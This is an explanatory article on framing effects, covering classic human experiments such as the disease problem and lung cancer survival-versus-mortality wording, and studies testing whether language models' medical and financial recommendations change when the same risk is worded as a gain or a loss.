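# How the wording of a risk changes the medical and financial advice of language models

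## What is a framing effect, and when do two descriptions state the same risk?

A doctor can describe an operation by its survival rate, 90%, or by its death rate, 10%. The two figures are equivalent, since each can be worked out from the other, but people tend to view the operation more favorably when they read the survival rate. Psychologists call this a framing effect, which is a change in choice or advice that comes from the wording alone. The wording is called the frame. A gain frame puts the good outcome first, such as patients who live or money that an investor keeps, and a loss frame starts with the bad outcome.

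Researchers have studied framing effects in people since the early 1980s. A newer question is whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show them too. People ask these models whether to have an operation or sell falling shares, and they type in the figures in whatever form a doctor, leaflet or bank used. If a model recommends surgery to someone who writes "90% survive" but advises against it to someone who writes "10% die", its advice depends on how the risk happened to be worded. To test for this, a researcher needs a clear rule for when two descriptions state the same risk, and some idea of how much the wording changes people's own choices.

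### The disease problem

The best-known demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose A, the sure option. Another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths. With one program, 400 people would die. With the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure option.

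The two programs save the same number of people on average. The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Program A saves 1 × 200 = 200 people, and Program B saves an average of (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200. The expected number of deaths is 400 under both programs.

Preferring the sure option is not a mistake in itself. A person may dislike gambling with lives, and standard decision theory can accommodate a preference for either program, as Kühberger (2023) notes in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*. It cannot accommodate a majority for the sure option under one wording and a majority for the gamble under the other. Each student saw only one version, so the evidence is a difference between groups, not a contradiction in any one student's answers. The framing gap is the size of that difference, 72% minus 22%, or 50 percentage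 points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation was prospect theory, an account of how people in fact value risky options. In this theory people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and the wording can move the reference point. "Saved" suggests a starting point of 600 dead, from which every survivor is a gain. "Die" suggests a starting point of nobody dead, from which every death is a loss, as Giuliani, Cannito and colleagues (2022) explain in *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*. A value function, *v*, then turns gains and losses into felt value. It flattens out in both directions, so that the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and it is steeper for losses than for gains. Kühberger gives the usual formula, with the median values that Tversky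 and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses.

Take the disease problem and leave the probabilities at face value. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, about 106. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, about 93, so the sure option wins. In the loss frame the certain death of 400 people comes to about −439 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths to about −418, so the gamble looks like the lesser evil. The multiplier of 2.25 applies to both options in the loss frame and makes no difference to which one wins. The flattening of the curve is enough to produce the reversal. (In the full theory people also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which adds to the appeal of a sure gain and to the sting of a sure loss.)

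Financial choices can be framed in the same way. *A reassessment of the Resistance to Framing scale* (Geiger, Vintr and Rachev, 2022) describes an investor with $6,000 in the shares of a green energy company during a downturn. One strategy saves $2,000. The other has a 33% chance of saving everything and a 67% chance of saving nothing. Saying instead that the first strategy loses $4,000 puts the same outcome in a loss frame.

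### Lung cancer, and two kinds of framing

Nobody has to choose between Program A and Program B. Cancer patients do have to choose between treatments, and McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer. The choice was between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read how many of 100 patients would be alive at each stage, others how many would be dead. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, reprint the figures:

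| Of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery kills some patients immediately, but more patients are alive after five years than with radiation. Of the 247 people who read the survival figures, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the death figures. Support for surgery was therefore 82% in the first group and 56% in the second, a framing gap of 26 points. These 583 people are about half of the full sample, for which *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) gives support for surgery as 75% and 58%.

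Medical training did not reduce the effect. McNeil and colleagues found a shift in the same direction in all three groups, and Tversky and Kahneman add that it was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. Statistics.com's *Puzzle: Surgery or Radiation*, a secondary account, reports that 84% of physicians favored surgery under the survival wording and 50% under the death wording.

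In the disease problem, the gain frame made people cautious, but here it moved them towards surgery, which carries a risk of immediate death. Gain wording therefore doesn't always make people more cautious. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a fall in the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems more important than a rise in survival from 90% to 100%, so radiation looks better when the outcomes are described as deaths.

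Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that mixed results of this sort arise because researchers had been using the word "framing" for different things. In risky-choice framing, people choose between options that differ in risk, usually a sure result and a gamble, and the wording presents both as gains or both as losses. In attribute framing, the wording changes the description of a single thing. In the standard example, people valued ground beef labelled "80% lean" at 8 cents a pound more than ground beef labelled "20% fat", according to Levin and Lauriola in *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing*. Prospect theory explains little here because there is no gamble. The usual explanation is that a favourable word brings to mind favourable associations, which make the thing look better.

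The lung cancer problem has features of both risky-choice and attribute framing. It is a choice between two risky treatments, but the wording changes how each treatment's success rate is described, and "alive" makes surgery more appealing, much as "lean" does for beef. Many medical questions have this form. The typology of Levin and colleagues also includes goal framing, which stresses either the benefits of doing something or the disadvantages of not doing it. Kühberger finds only very small effects for goal framing, most of them statistically insignificant.

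### When two statements give the same risk

Tversky and Kahneman use the term "invariance" for the principle that a preference between options should not depend on how someone describes them. The principle applies only when the descriptions are equivalent in substance, so a framing experiment needs a test of equivalence.

Two descriptions of a single risk are equivalent when one gives the probability *p* of an event *E*, such as death within 30 days of an operation, and the other gives the probability 1 − *p* that *E* does not happen. These are complementary probabilities, which add up to 100%. Both descriptions must refer to the same event, the same patients and the same period. "90% are alive after 30 days" and "10% have died within 30 days" state the same risk. "90% survive the operation" and "66% die within five years" do not, because they cover different periods, although both are true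 of the surgery in the table above. "90% benefit" and "10% have complications" also state different risks, since a patient who does not benefit may have no complications, and one who benefits may still have them.

Comparing two descriptions of a financial risk also requires checking the starting amount. A person who receives $6 and then loses $4 ends up with the same amount as a person who receives $2, and experimenters use such initial payments to present the same final result as a gain or a loss. A similar-looking pair of questions in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper involves different final results. In one, 84% of respondents chose a sure $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Psychologists call this pattern a reflection effect. An adviser who treats the two questions differently is not being inconsistent, because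 the outcomes differ.

Even when the arithmetic is correct, two descriptions may not convey the same risk, because a reader can misunderstand one and not the other. Macchi and Zulato suspected this of the lung cancer figures. The death counts are cumulative, so the 32 who have died after one year include the 10 who died in surgery. Someone who reads each number as additional deaths gets 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 dead out of 100, and several participants complained about this. The survival figures don't invite the same mistake. In one experiment with 180 students, they compared the original wording with a version that gave the additional deaths in each period (10, then 22 more, then 34 more). With the original wording, 64.4% chose surgery in the survival frame and 22.2% in the death frame. With the new wording, the shares were 73.3% and 71.1%, and the framing effect had gone.

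That is a serious objection to the most famous medical example, though not to medical framing effects in general. Macchi and Zulato themselves cite an earlier experiment by Almashat and colleagues in which the effect persisted when the figures were broken down by period, and they present misreading as only one possible explanation. Adding up the wrong numbers also can't explain why people pay more for beef described as lean.

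In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" leaves the other 400 unmentioned, while the description of the gamble states both outcomes. According to Kühberger, the framing effect disappears when experimenters complete the sure option ("200 saved and 400 not saved"), and also when they remove the corresponding half of the gamble. One theory that fits this result, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people reduce the numbers to a gist. They prefer "some people will be saved" to "some will be saved or none will", but they prefer "some will die or none will die" to "some will die". Stating the missing half removes this contrast. A careful test of framing therefore states its totals, so that readers don't have to guess the remainder. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Psychology of Framing* that a speaker's choice between two equivalent wordings itself conveys information,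 but that is a separate question.

Medical results are often reported as a relative risk reduction without the baseline risk, which fails the equivalence test. Suppose that 6% of patients die on an old drug and 4% on a new one. The absolute risk reduction is 2 percentage points, and the relative risk reduction is a third, because 2 is a third of 6. "The new drug cuts deaths by a third" is true, but it can't be converted into a survival rate. If *b* is the baseline risk and *r* the relative reduction, the new risk is *b* × (1 − *r*) and the absolute reduction is *b* × *r*, so neither can be calculated without *b*. *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* reports that a 50% relative reduction saves 50 lives in every 1,000 if the baseline risk is 10%, 25 if it is 5%, and 5 if it is 1%. A patient could consistently accept unpleasant side effects for the first of these benefits but not for the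 last. Adding the baseline, as in "6% die on the old drug, and the new one cuts that by a third", gives the same information as the two death rates.

Researchers in Geneva compared these formats in a postal survey, which the American College of Physicians' publication I.M. Matters describes in *Risk framing alters perception of benefit*. They wrote to every doctor in Geneva and to recently hospitalised patients, and 1,431 doctors (56%) and 1,121 patients (65%) replied. Everyone read about an imaginary trial of an old and a new drug, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to see the result in one of four formats. The table gives the share who rated the new drug as more effective.

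| Format | Doctors | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Survival: 96% against 94% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Deaths: 4% against 6% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Deaths lower by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

The survival and death formats pass the equivalence test, yet the share of favourable ratings differed between them by 16.5 points among doctors and 15.1 among patients. This is a framing effect, and there were no cumulative figures to misread. The much higher share for the relative figure reflects both wording and missing information. Compared with people who saw all three formats, those who saw only the relative figure had odds of a favourable rating more than four times as high, those who saw only the survival figures had less than half the odds, and those who saw only the death figures did not differ significantly. Using the first group as the benchmark is debatable, because fewer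 patients die on the new drug in every format, so a reader who takes the numbers literally should call it more effective each time. The comparison between doctors and patients does not depend on the benchmark. None of the differences between doctors and patients was significant, which surprised the researchers because they had expected doctors to work out the death rate from the survival rate.

### How large the effect is in people

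The 50-point gap of 1981 is larger than the effect later studies usually found. Kühberger collects the later estimates for risky-choice framing, most of them in Cohen's *d*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A 1998 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, with about 30,000 participants, gave 0.31. An extended meta-analysis from 2018, corrected for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, gave 0.52. Many Labs, a project that pooled results from many laboratories running the same experiments, gave 0.60. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* found a slightly larger effect, 0.69, at a time when the disease scenario was no longer far-fetched.

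Percentages are easier to compare with a model's answers. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of problems like the disease problem, 63% of people chose the sure option in the gain frame and 41% in the loss frame, a framing gap of 22 points. Kühberger also reports 2022 experiments in which DeKay and colleagues varied what was at stake (lives, money, animals or crops), the size of the stakes, the probabilities and the layout. The gap averaged about 26 points. The typical human effect is therefore roughly half the famous one from the original disease problem. It also varies with the design of the experiment, from a *d* of 0.16 to one of 0.91 in the 2018 analysis.

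There is less evidence on attribute framing. Kühberger knows of only one meta-analysis, on food, in which gain wording clearly improved people's attitudes (0.82) but had almost no effect on their intentions (0.05). *Describing treatment effects to patients* (Moxey et al., 2003), a systematic review of 40 experiments on medical treatment, found that people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read survival rates as when they read death rates (ratio 1.51, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64).

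Almost all of these people were responding to an imagined illness. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world*, studied how 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians decided on follow-up treatment, and found no significant link between the framing of the outcomes and the treatment chosen. A sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. Still, a patient in a consulting room has more information than one sentence with a percentage in it, so questionnaire results may overstate the effect of wording there.

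Unlike a patient, a language model recommends a treatment that somebody else will undergo. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2013) tested the two roles separately. The researchers gave 404 first-year medical students in China a choice between surgery, which half of the patients survive and after which 40 of 100 are alive five years later, and radiation, which everyone survives and after which 20 of 100 are alive five years later. To avoid counting deaths twice, the death wording for surgery said that 50 die in the operation and 10 of the 50 survivors die within five years. The students answered on a scale from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery). Those who chose for themselves averaged 2.64 with survival figures and 2.28 with death figures, a difference that was not significant. Those who advised a patient averaged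 3.41 and 2.16. A version with both sets of figures averaged 3.03. The evidence that advisers and patients respond differently to the wording is borderline (p = 0.045), and one study of first-year students is not enough to establish it. The effect of the wording on the advice itself was highly significant (p < 0.001).

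## Does a model's medical advice change when survival rates become death rates?

When chatbots came into wide use, researchers tested them for framing effects with vignettes (short written cases) that psychologists had already used on people. According to *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, a set of such tasks and found human-like behavior on several of them. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), Talboy and Fuller used the disease problem, asking ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023 to choose between the two programs. They repeated the test in August with GPT-4 added. Their prompt told each model to imagine that it was a human without reference materials and to answer without disclaimers.

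In both March and August, ChatGPT-3.5 preferred the sure program when the wording was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about deaths. GPT-4 did the same in August, after correctly calculating that the two programs were equal on average. It justified the sure program by the guarantee of saving 200 people, and the gamble by the chance that nobody would die. Bard's choice changed with the wording in March, but in August it chose the sure program under both wordings.

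Talboy and Fuller report a single answer for each model, wording and date. Chatbots usually vary their answers to the same prompt at random, so one answer per wording can't show whether a difference comes from the wording or from chance. Bard's improvement may have come from an update or from chance.

*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) came closer to medical advice. The researchers told GPT-3.5 about a medicine tested on 100 ill patients, saying either that 70 improved or that 30 did not, which are equivalent. They then asked how a hypothetical doctor would rate the medicine's efficacy from 1 to 7, because ChatGPT tended to avoid definite answers about medical decisions. They reported a human-like pattern in GPT-3.5.

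### GPT-4 and the lung cancer case

*Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024), published in NEJM AI, tested models' recommendations for ten biases known to affect medical decisions, using one vignette for each bias. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that every vignette had two versions. In the framing vignette, one version gave the results of lung cancer surgery as survival statistics and the other as mortality statistics.

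Wang and Redelmeier tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the question) to tell the model to answer as a clinician with a given specialty, length of experience, gender and practice location. They created 500 of these simulated clinicians and gave each one both versions of all ten vignettes, so a full run produced 10,000 answers. The answers were open-ended, not picked from a list.

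GPT-4 showed a bias in nine of the ten vignettes. Wang and Redelmeier's abstract gives figures for four of the biases, including the one that GPT-4 avoided:

| Bias | What differed between the versions | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Survival or mortality statistics | Recommended surgery | 75% against 12% |
| Primacy | Case opens with coughing up blood or with chronic lung disease | Listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis | 100% against 26% |
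| Hindsight | Patient later died or recovered | Rated the same treatment as inappropriate | 85% against 0% |
| Base-rate neglect | Disease common or rare | Corrected for false positives on a screening test | 94% against 93% |

Only the lung cancer result is a framing effect in the strict sense. The primacy vignette changes the order of the facts, and the hindsight vignette changes whether the patient dies or recovers.

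GPT-4's framing gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 points in earlier research on physicians. The 34-point gap probably comes from the 1982 lung cancer study, because Statistics.com reports that 84% of the physicians in that study supported surgery when given survival figures and 50% when given death figures. If so, GPT-4 was less inclined to surgery than the physicians under both wordings, by 9 points with survival figures and 38 points with death figures, and its larger gap comes entirely from its response to the death figures. The comparison is rough because the physicians had to choose between surgery and radiation, while GPT-4 wrote a free-form recommendation and could recommend neither.

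A version of the case with both survival and death figures would show whether survival figures raised GPT-4's support for surgery or death figures lowered it. Peng and colleagues found that medical students leaned more towards surgery when given both sets of figures than when given only the death figures, so in people the shift may come from seeing death figures without survival figures. Because GPT-4 was given only one set of figures at a time, we can't tell whether the same is true of it.

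Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect on the lung cancer case. It did show other biases, some in the opposite direction from the usual human bias. In a vignette about giving in to pressure, for example, it was less likely to order a test when someone had requested it. So not every language model has a framing effect as large as GPT-4's, and a doctor who knows how one model behaves can't assume the same of another.

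Gemini may have shown no framing effect because it treated the survival and death figures as the same information, or because it gave nearly everyone the same recommendation whatever the figures were. If a model recommends surgery in 99% of answers under one wording, the other wording can hardly raise that share, and a general preference for surgery may be strong enough to keep it from falling. A framing gap of zero is much more reassuring if the model's recommendation also changes when the risk itself changes, for example when the surgical death rate is 40% instead of 10%.

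In an editorial on the study, Zwaan recommended that clinicians try to refute a model's suggestions instead of looking for confirmation. One simple way to do this is to restate a survival rate as a death rate, or the reverse, and ask the model again.

### What 500 simulated clinicians can show

All the answers attributed to GPT-4 came from one model, so the figure of 500 is not a count of clinicians surveyed. A persona is a piece of text in the prompt. Varying it produces many answers, so that chance variation averages out, and shows whether the effect depends on one way of setting up the conversation.

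The effect did not depend on the persona. Petrova reports that family physician personas showed slightly more bias overall and geriatrician personas slightly less, but the differences were not statistically significant. No specialty, length of experience or location protected against the biases. Telling GPT-4 to act as a more experienced doctor is therefore unlikely to reduce them.

The large number of answers also rules out chance as an explanation for the framing gap. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares recommending surgery and *n* is the number of answers to each version, the standard error of the gap is approximately

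√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

With shares of 0.75 and 0.12 and 500 answers to each version, the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 percentage points. If the answers are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 58 to 68 points. Talboy and Fuller collected only single answers, so the same calculation isn't possible for their results.

Because each persona received both versions, the results also say something about individual cases. If 75% of personas recommended surgery with survival figures and only 12% with death figures, at least 63% of them, or 315 out of 500, must have dropped the recommendation when the wording changed. The human lung cancer study can't support a statement like this, since each person in it saw only one version. (Some of the 315 might also have changed their answer on a second run of the same version. Random changes go in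 both directions, though, and would not produce a 63-point difference between the two totals.)

There was only one framing vignette, so the narrow confidence interval applies only to that case, in this model, with this kind of prompt. Running the case another 5,000 times would make the estimate more precise but would not show how GPT-4 responds to figures on heart surgery or chemotherapy. A researcher would need more cases to find that out.

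The personas' answers also don't establish how 500 real clinicians would have answered. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) examined a similar substitution in mental health, with models filling in depression and anxiety questionnaires as simulated patients. The researchers described the patients either in clinical terms or as a narrative. The clinical description raised DeepSeek-V3's scores by 0.74 points and made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's. The shift in DeepSeek-V3 was a quarter of the smallest error they found when comparing simulated scores with those of the real population. Simulated doctors might be more realistic than simulated patients, but the lung cancer study doesn't establish that. Its result is best read as a measurement of GPT-4, with the personas as variations in the prompt.

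A model could misread the cumulative death figures in the original lung cancer case, as Macchi and Zulato suspected people do, and overestimate the danger of surgery. A test can rule this out by giving figures for a single period.

### A case that the models may have read about

The lung cancer study is one of the most widely retold experiments in medical psychology. *Flipping Patients and Frames*, an article on the relationship between doctors and patients, describes the choice between surgery and radiation and the two ways of presenting the figures, as do many textbooks and web pages. A language model trained on such texts may recognize the vignette and answer from memory instead of working from the numbers.

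If a model saw descriptions of the experiment in training, it is hard to say which way they would bias the result. The descriptions link survival rates with a choice of surgery and death rates with more support for radiation, so a model that reproduces the association would show an exaggerated framing effect. But they also usually explain that the two sets of figures are equivalent, and a model that has learned this could give consistent answers on the famous case and still be sensitive to wording on a new one. Exposure in training may therefore have affected both the 63-point gap in GPT-4 and the absence of a gap in Gemini-1.0-Pro. It may also have contributed to GPT-4's success on base-rate neglect, because the screening test problem is also common in textbooks.

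Two experiments on other medical questions suggest that familiarity affects models' answers. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and ethics cases. In one case, parents refuse a treatment for their child. When the researchers changed it so that the parents had already consented, many models still answered the familiar version and recommended overriding the refusal, as Sandle reports in Digital Journal.

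In the other experiment, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". All six models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, became less accurate, according to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*. The change may also have made the questions harder, since choosing "none" requires rejecting every other option. The drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than the parental consent case, where the altered facts made the question easier.

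Neither experiment varied survival and death rates. A researcher could test whether memorization explains the lung cancer result by keeping the problem's structure but changing the disease and percentages and inventing names for the treatments. If GPT-4's gap stayed close to 63 points, memorization would not be the reason for it.

### Uniform answers from reasoning models

GPT-4 and Gemini-1.0-Pro are conversational models, which answer directly. Newer reasoning models first work through a problem in written steps, known as a chain of thought. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, a follow-up study in BMJ Quality and Safety, tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten medical scenarios. The researchers measured bias as the difference between a model's responses to different versions of the same scenario, and they compared the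 responses with those of 2,507 physicians.

One model avoided six of the ten biases. Four biases persisted across the models: hindsight, decoy effects (an extra, inferior option changes the choice between the others), the post hoc fallacy (taking an earlier event for the cause of a later one) and a bias connected with Occam's razor, the preference for a single explanation. Framing is not among these four, so it was probably one of the six that the best model avoided. This inference assumes that the ten scenarios cover the same biases as the 2024 study and that the four persistent biases are the ones the best model failed to avoid. It doesn't show how large any framing effect that remained in the other models was.

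The model that avoided six biases also gave nearly uniform answers, which the researchers call intransigence. They measured it with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how varied a set of outcomes is. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that fall into category *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

With two categories, the entropy *H* ranges from 0 bits, when every answer is the same, to 1 bit, when half the answers recommend surgery and half do not. GPT-4's answers in the 2024 study, divided into surgery and anything else, had an entropy of about 0.81 bits under the survival wording (75% surgery) and 0.53 bits under the death wording (12% surgery). A model that recommended surgery in 99% of answers would have an entropy of 0.08 bits.

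A model can have low entropy and still show a framing effect. For example, a model that always recommends surgery when given survival figures and never does when given death figures has an entropy of 0 under each wording but a framing gap of 100 points. A uniform model has no gap only if it gives the same answer to both versions. This seems to be what happened with the six avoided biases, and the paper's subtitle attributes the improvement to "model intransigence".

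Whether this uniformity is a fault depends on what one expects of an adviser. The scenarios were "nuanced", with no single obviously correct response, so a model that always gives the same recommendation may hide reasonable disagreement among doctors, and a patient could mistake a close decision for a clear one. However, comparing one model with 2,507 physicians makes the model look rigid almost by definition, because entropy across the physicians measures disagreement between people. One physician who saw the same case many times might also give the same answer each time, and that would not be considered a fault.

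A fairer test of rigidity would change something that should affect the advice, such as the patient's age or the chance of dying in the operation, and check whether the advice changes. A model should pass this test and also give the same advice whether it is told "90% survive" or "10% die". Entropy can't show whether a model does both, because it only measures how much the answers vary when the identical case is repeated.

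The reasoning models' responses also differed significantly from the physicians' in all ten scenarios. These differences are harder to interpret than a framing gap, because when a model differs from the average physician, either may be wrong.

One reasoning model did better, but step-by-step reasoning may not be the reason. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared ordinary and reasoning versions of two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, and found that reasoning did not consistently protect against bias. It used BiasMedQA, a set of medical exam questions with misleading remarks added, which covers seven biases but not framing.

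### Few direct tests on newer models

Few studies have switched survival rates to death rates and recorded the model's recommendation. Of the studies discussed here, only the 2024 experiment has published percentages for a treatment choice under both wordings, and its models are now several generations old. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, from November 2026, lists only two recent studies of gain and loss framing in current models, in medicine or any other field.

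Wang and Redelmeier returned to the subject in *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (2025). They gave an OpenAI model ten clinical cases, with and without a warning about cognitive biases. The warning did not completely remove any of the biases. The abstract reports only the overall result, but if the cases were those from their 2024 study, the framing effect was one of the biases that remained.

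Most of the newer medical studies with "framing" in their titles vary something other than whether a risk is given as a survival rate or a death rate. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) comes closest, comparing gain and loss wordings of the same probability across high-stakes decisions. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) varies whether the question is worded positively or negatively. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* varies the patient's voice and anxiety in 67 real cases of brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that may burst.

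That last study's design could be the basis for a better test of survival and mortality wording. Its researchers gave every case to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under four conditions, which produced 804 answers. They could compare these with the decisions of a hospital team, which had recommended observation in 49 cases and intervention in 18. They also counted the answers in which a model gave no definite recommendation. The same design, with the risk of the operation stated first as survival and then as death, would answer the question for dozens of patients instead of one textbook case. It would also show whether a death rate changes a "yes" to a "no" or only to a "maybe", since both changes lower the share of answers recommending surgery.

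Some newer models do change their medical choices when the wording changes in other ways. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) had models choose between two patients, then added information about wealth, race or caring responsibilities in either neutral or moralized language. GPT-5-mini changed its choice almost every time the wording was moralized. GPT-5.2's increase was concentrated on wealth, where it changed its choice twice as often with moralized wording as with neutral wording. For caring responsibilities, its rate was almost the same under both wordings. All the models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5, shifted further towards one of the patients when the information about race was moralized than when it was neutral.

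These results make it risky to assume that wording doesn't affect newer models, but they don't measure the effect of switching between survival and death rates, as in the lung cancer problem. Moralized language adds a judgment about which facts should count, and a model may reasonably treat that as evidence of what the user values. Changing "90% survive" to "10% die" adds no such judgment, at least not explicitly.

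The effect of this wording on how models explain treatment to patients who are asked for consent appears to be untested. Hospitals can use a language model to explain an operation before a patient signs a consent form, and the model may receive the risk as a survival rate or as a death rate. A study could check whether the wording changes how serious the model makes the operation sound, whether the model mentions alternatives, and whether it also gives the patient the other figure. A test that only counts recommendations would miss these effects, because a consent explanation is not supposed to contain a recommendation.

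## Does a model's financial advice change when gains become losses?

The same plan to protect part of a threatened $600,000 fund can be said to "preserve $200,000" or "lose $400,000". In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Aadithya Chandramouli and Jeremy Gernand of Pennsylvania State University asked six models to choose between this safe plan and a gamble, gave them three similar problems, and analyzed 11,519 answers. Without further information, all six models chose the safe option much less often when the wording was about losses. This is probably the most thorough test of gain and loss wording on a money problem. But it concerns an organization's reserves, and very little comparable work tests the advice models give to a person with savings to invest.

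### The reserve fund and its mirror image

Chandramouli and Gernand tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. They had every model answer directly, with Gemini's reasoning step switched off. They did not test reasoning models, which Ge and colleagues had found largely insensitive to the frame in an earlier set of gambles.

The four scenarios concern an outbreak that threatens 600 people, a reserve fund of $600,000, a storm that threatens 600 units of municipal equipment and a wildfire that threatens 600 hectares of forest. In each, the safe option saves a third of what is at risk for certain, and the gamble saves either everything or nothing. The gamble has a one-in-three chance of success in the outbreak and storm scenarios, which makes the two options equal on average. In the fund and wildfire scenarios, the chance is unknown but "plausibly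 between 10% and 50%".

If the gamble succeeds with probability *p*, it preserves an average of *p* × $600,000 of the fund, which is between $60,000 and $300,000. This is more than the sure $200,000 only if *p* is above one third. At 30%, the midpoint of the range for *p*, the average is $180,000. A model can reasonably choose either option, but its choice shouldn't depend on the wording.

In the original set, the outbreak and the fund had only gain wording, and the storm and the wildfire had only loss wording. A model that took more risks with equipment and trees than with people and money, regardless of wording, would have appeared to show a framing effect. The researchers therefore wrote a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite wording. In the fund's mirrored version, the safe option loses $400,000 for certain, and the gamble has a 10% to 50% chance of losing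 nothing. Each model answered each version 30 times, each time in a new conversation with the options in random order, so each model gave 120 answers per wording.

The first three columns of figures in the results table are for models that read only the scenario. The last three give the framing gap when a model could also read up to two, three or four "cards" with further information.

| Model | Safe choice, gain wording | Safe choice, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
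|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |

Without cards, the gaps ran from 27 to 79 points. People typically show a gap of 22 to 26 points on such problems, so Gemini 2.5 Flash was close to that range and the other five models were well above it. Nearly all the differences between models came from the loss wording, because with the gain wording every model chose the safe option at least 83% of the time.

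As in the disease problem, the gain wording is incomplete. "$200,000 is preserved for certain" leaves out the other $400,000. Stating the missing part removes the framing effect in people. The omission may also cause some of the gap in the models, but the study has no version that states both parts in the scenario itself.

### What the cards added

Real decisions are rarely based on just two sentences, so the cards were meant to test whether wording matters less when the model reads more about the options. A scenario comes with seven cards, which cover the cost, timing and reliability of the two options, their benefits and side effects, the worst that could happen, and the people or things affected. On every card, one line describes the safe option and another describes the gamble. The model first saw the scenario and the card names, and listed the cards it wanted. It then read those cards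 and answered A or B.

These are some of the fund's cards:

| Card | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Secures $200,000 | Chance to secure the full $600,000 |
| Timing | Settled this quarter | Resolves next fiscal year |
| Worst case | $400,000 is lost | Likely (50% to 90%) that the full $600,000 is lost |
| Side effects | Minor short-term shortage of cash | Possible breach of a loan agreement |
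| Who is affected | The reserve fund only | The fund and the operating accounts that depend on it |

Every model had a smaller gap with two cards than with none. The gap was also smaller with three and four cards in every model except GPT-4o-mini, whose gap was almost back to its original size with three cards and larger than that with four. However, the gap rarely closed completely, and it was clearly below 10 points in only two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit.

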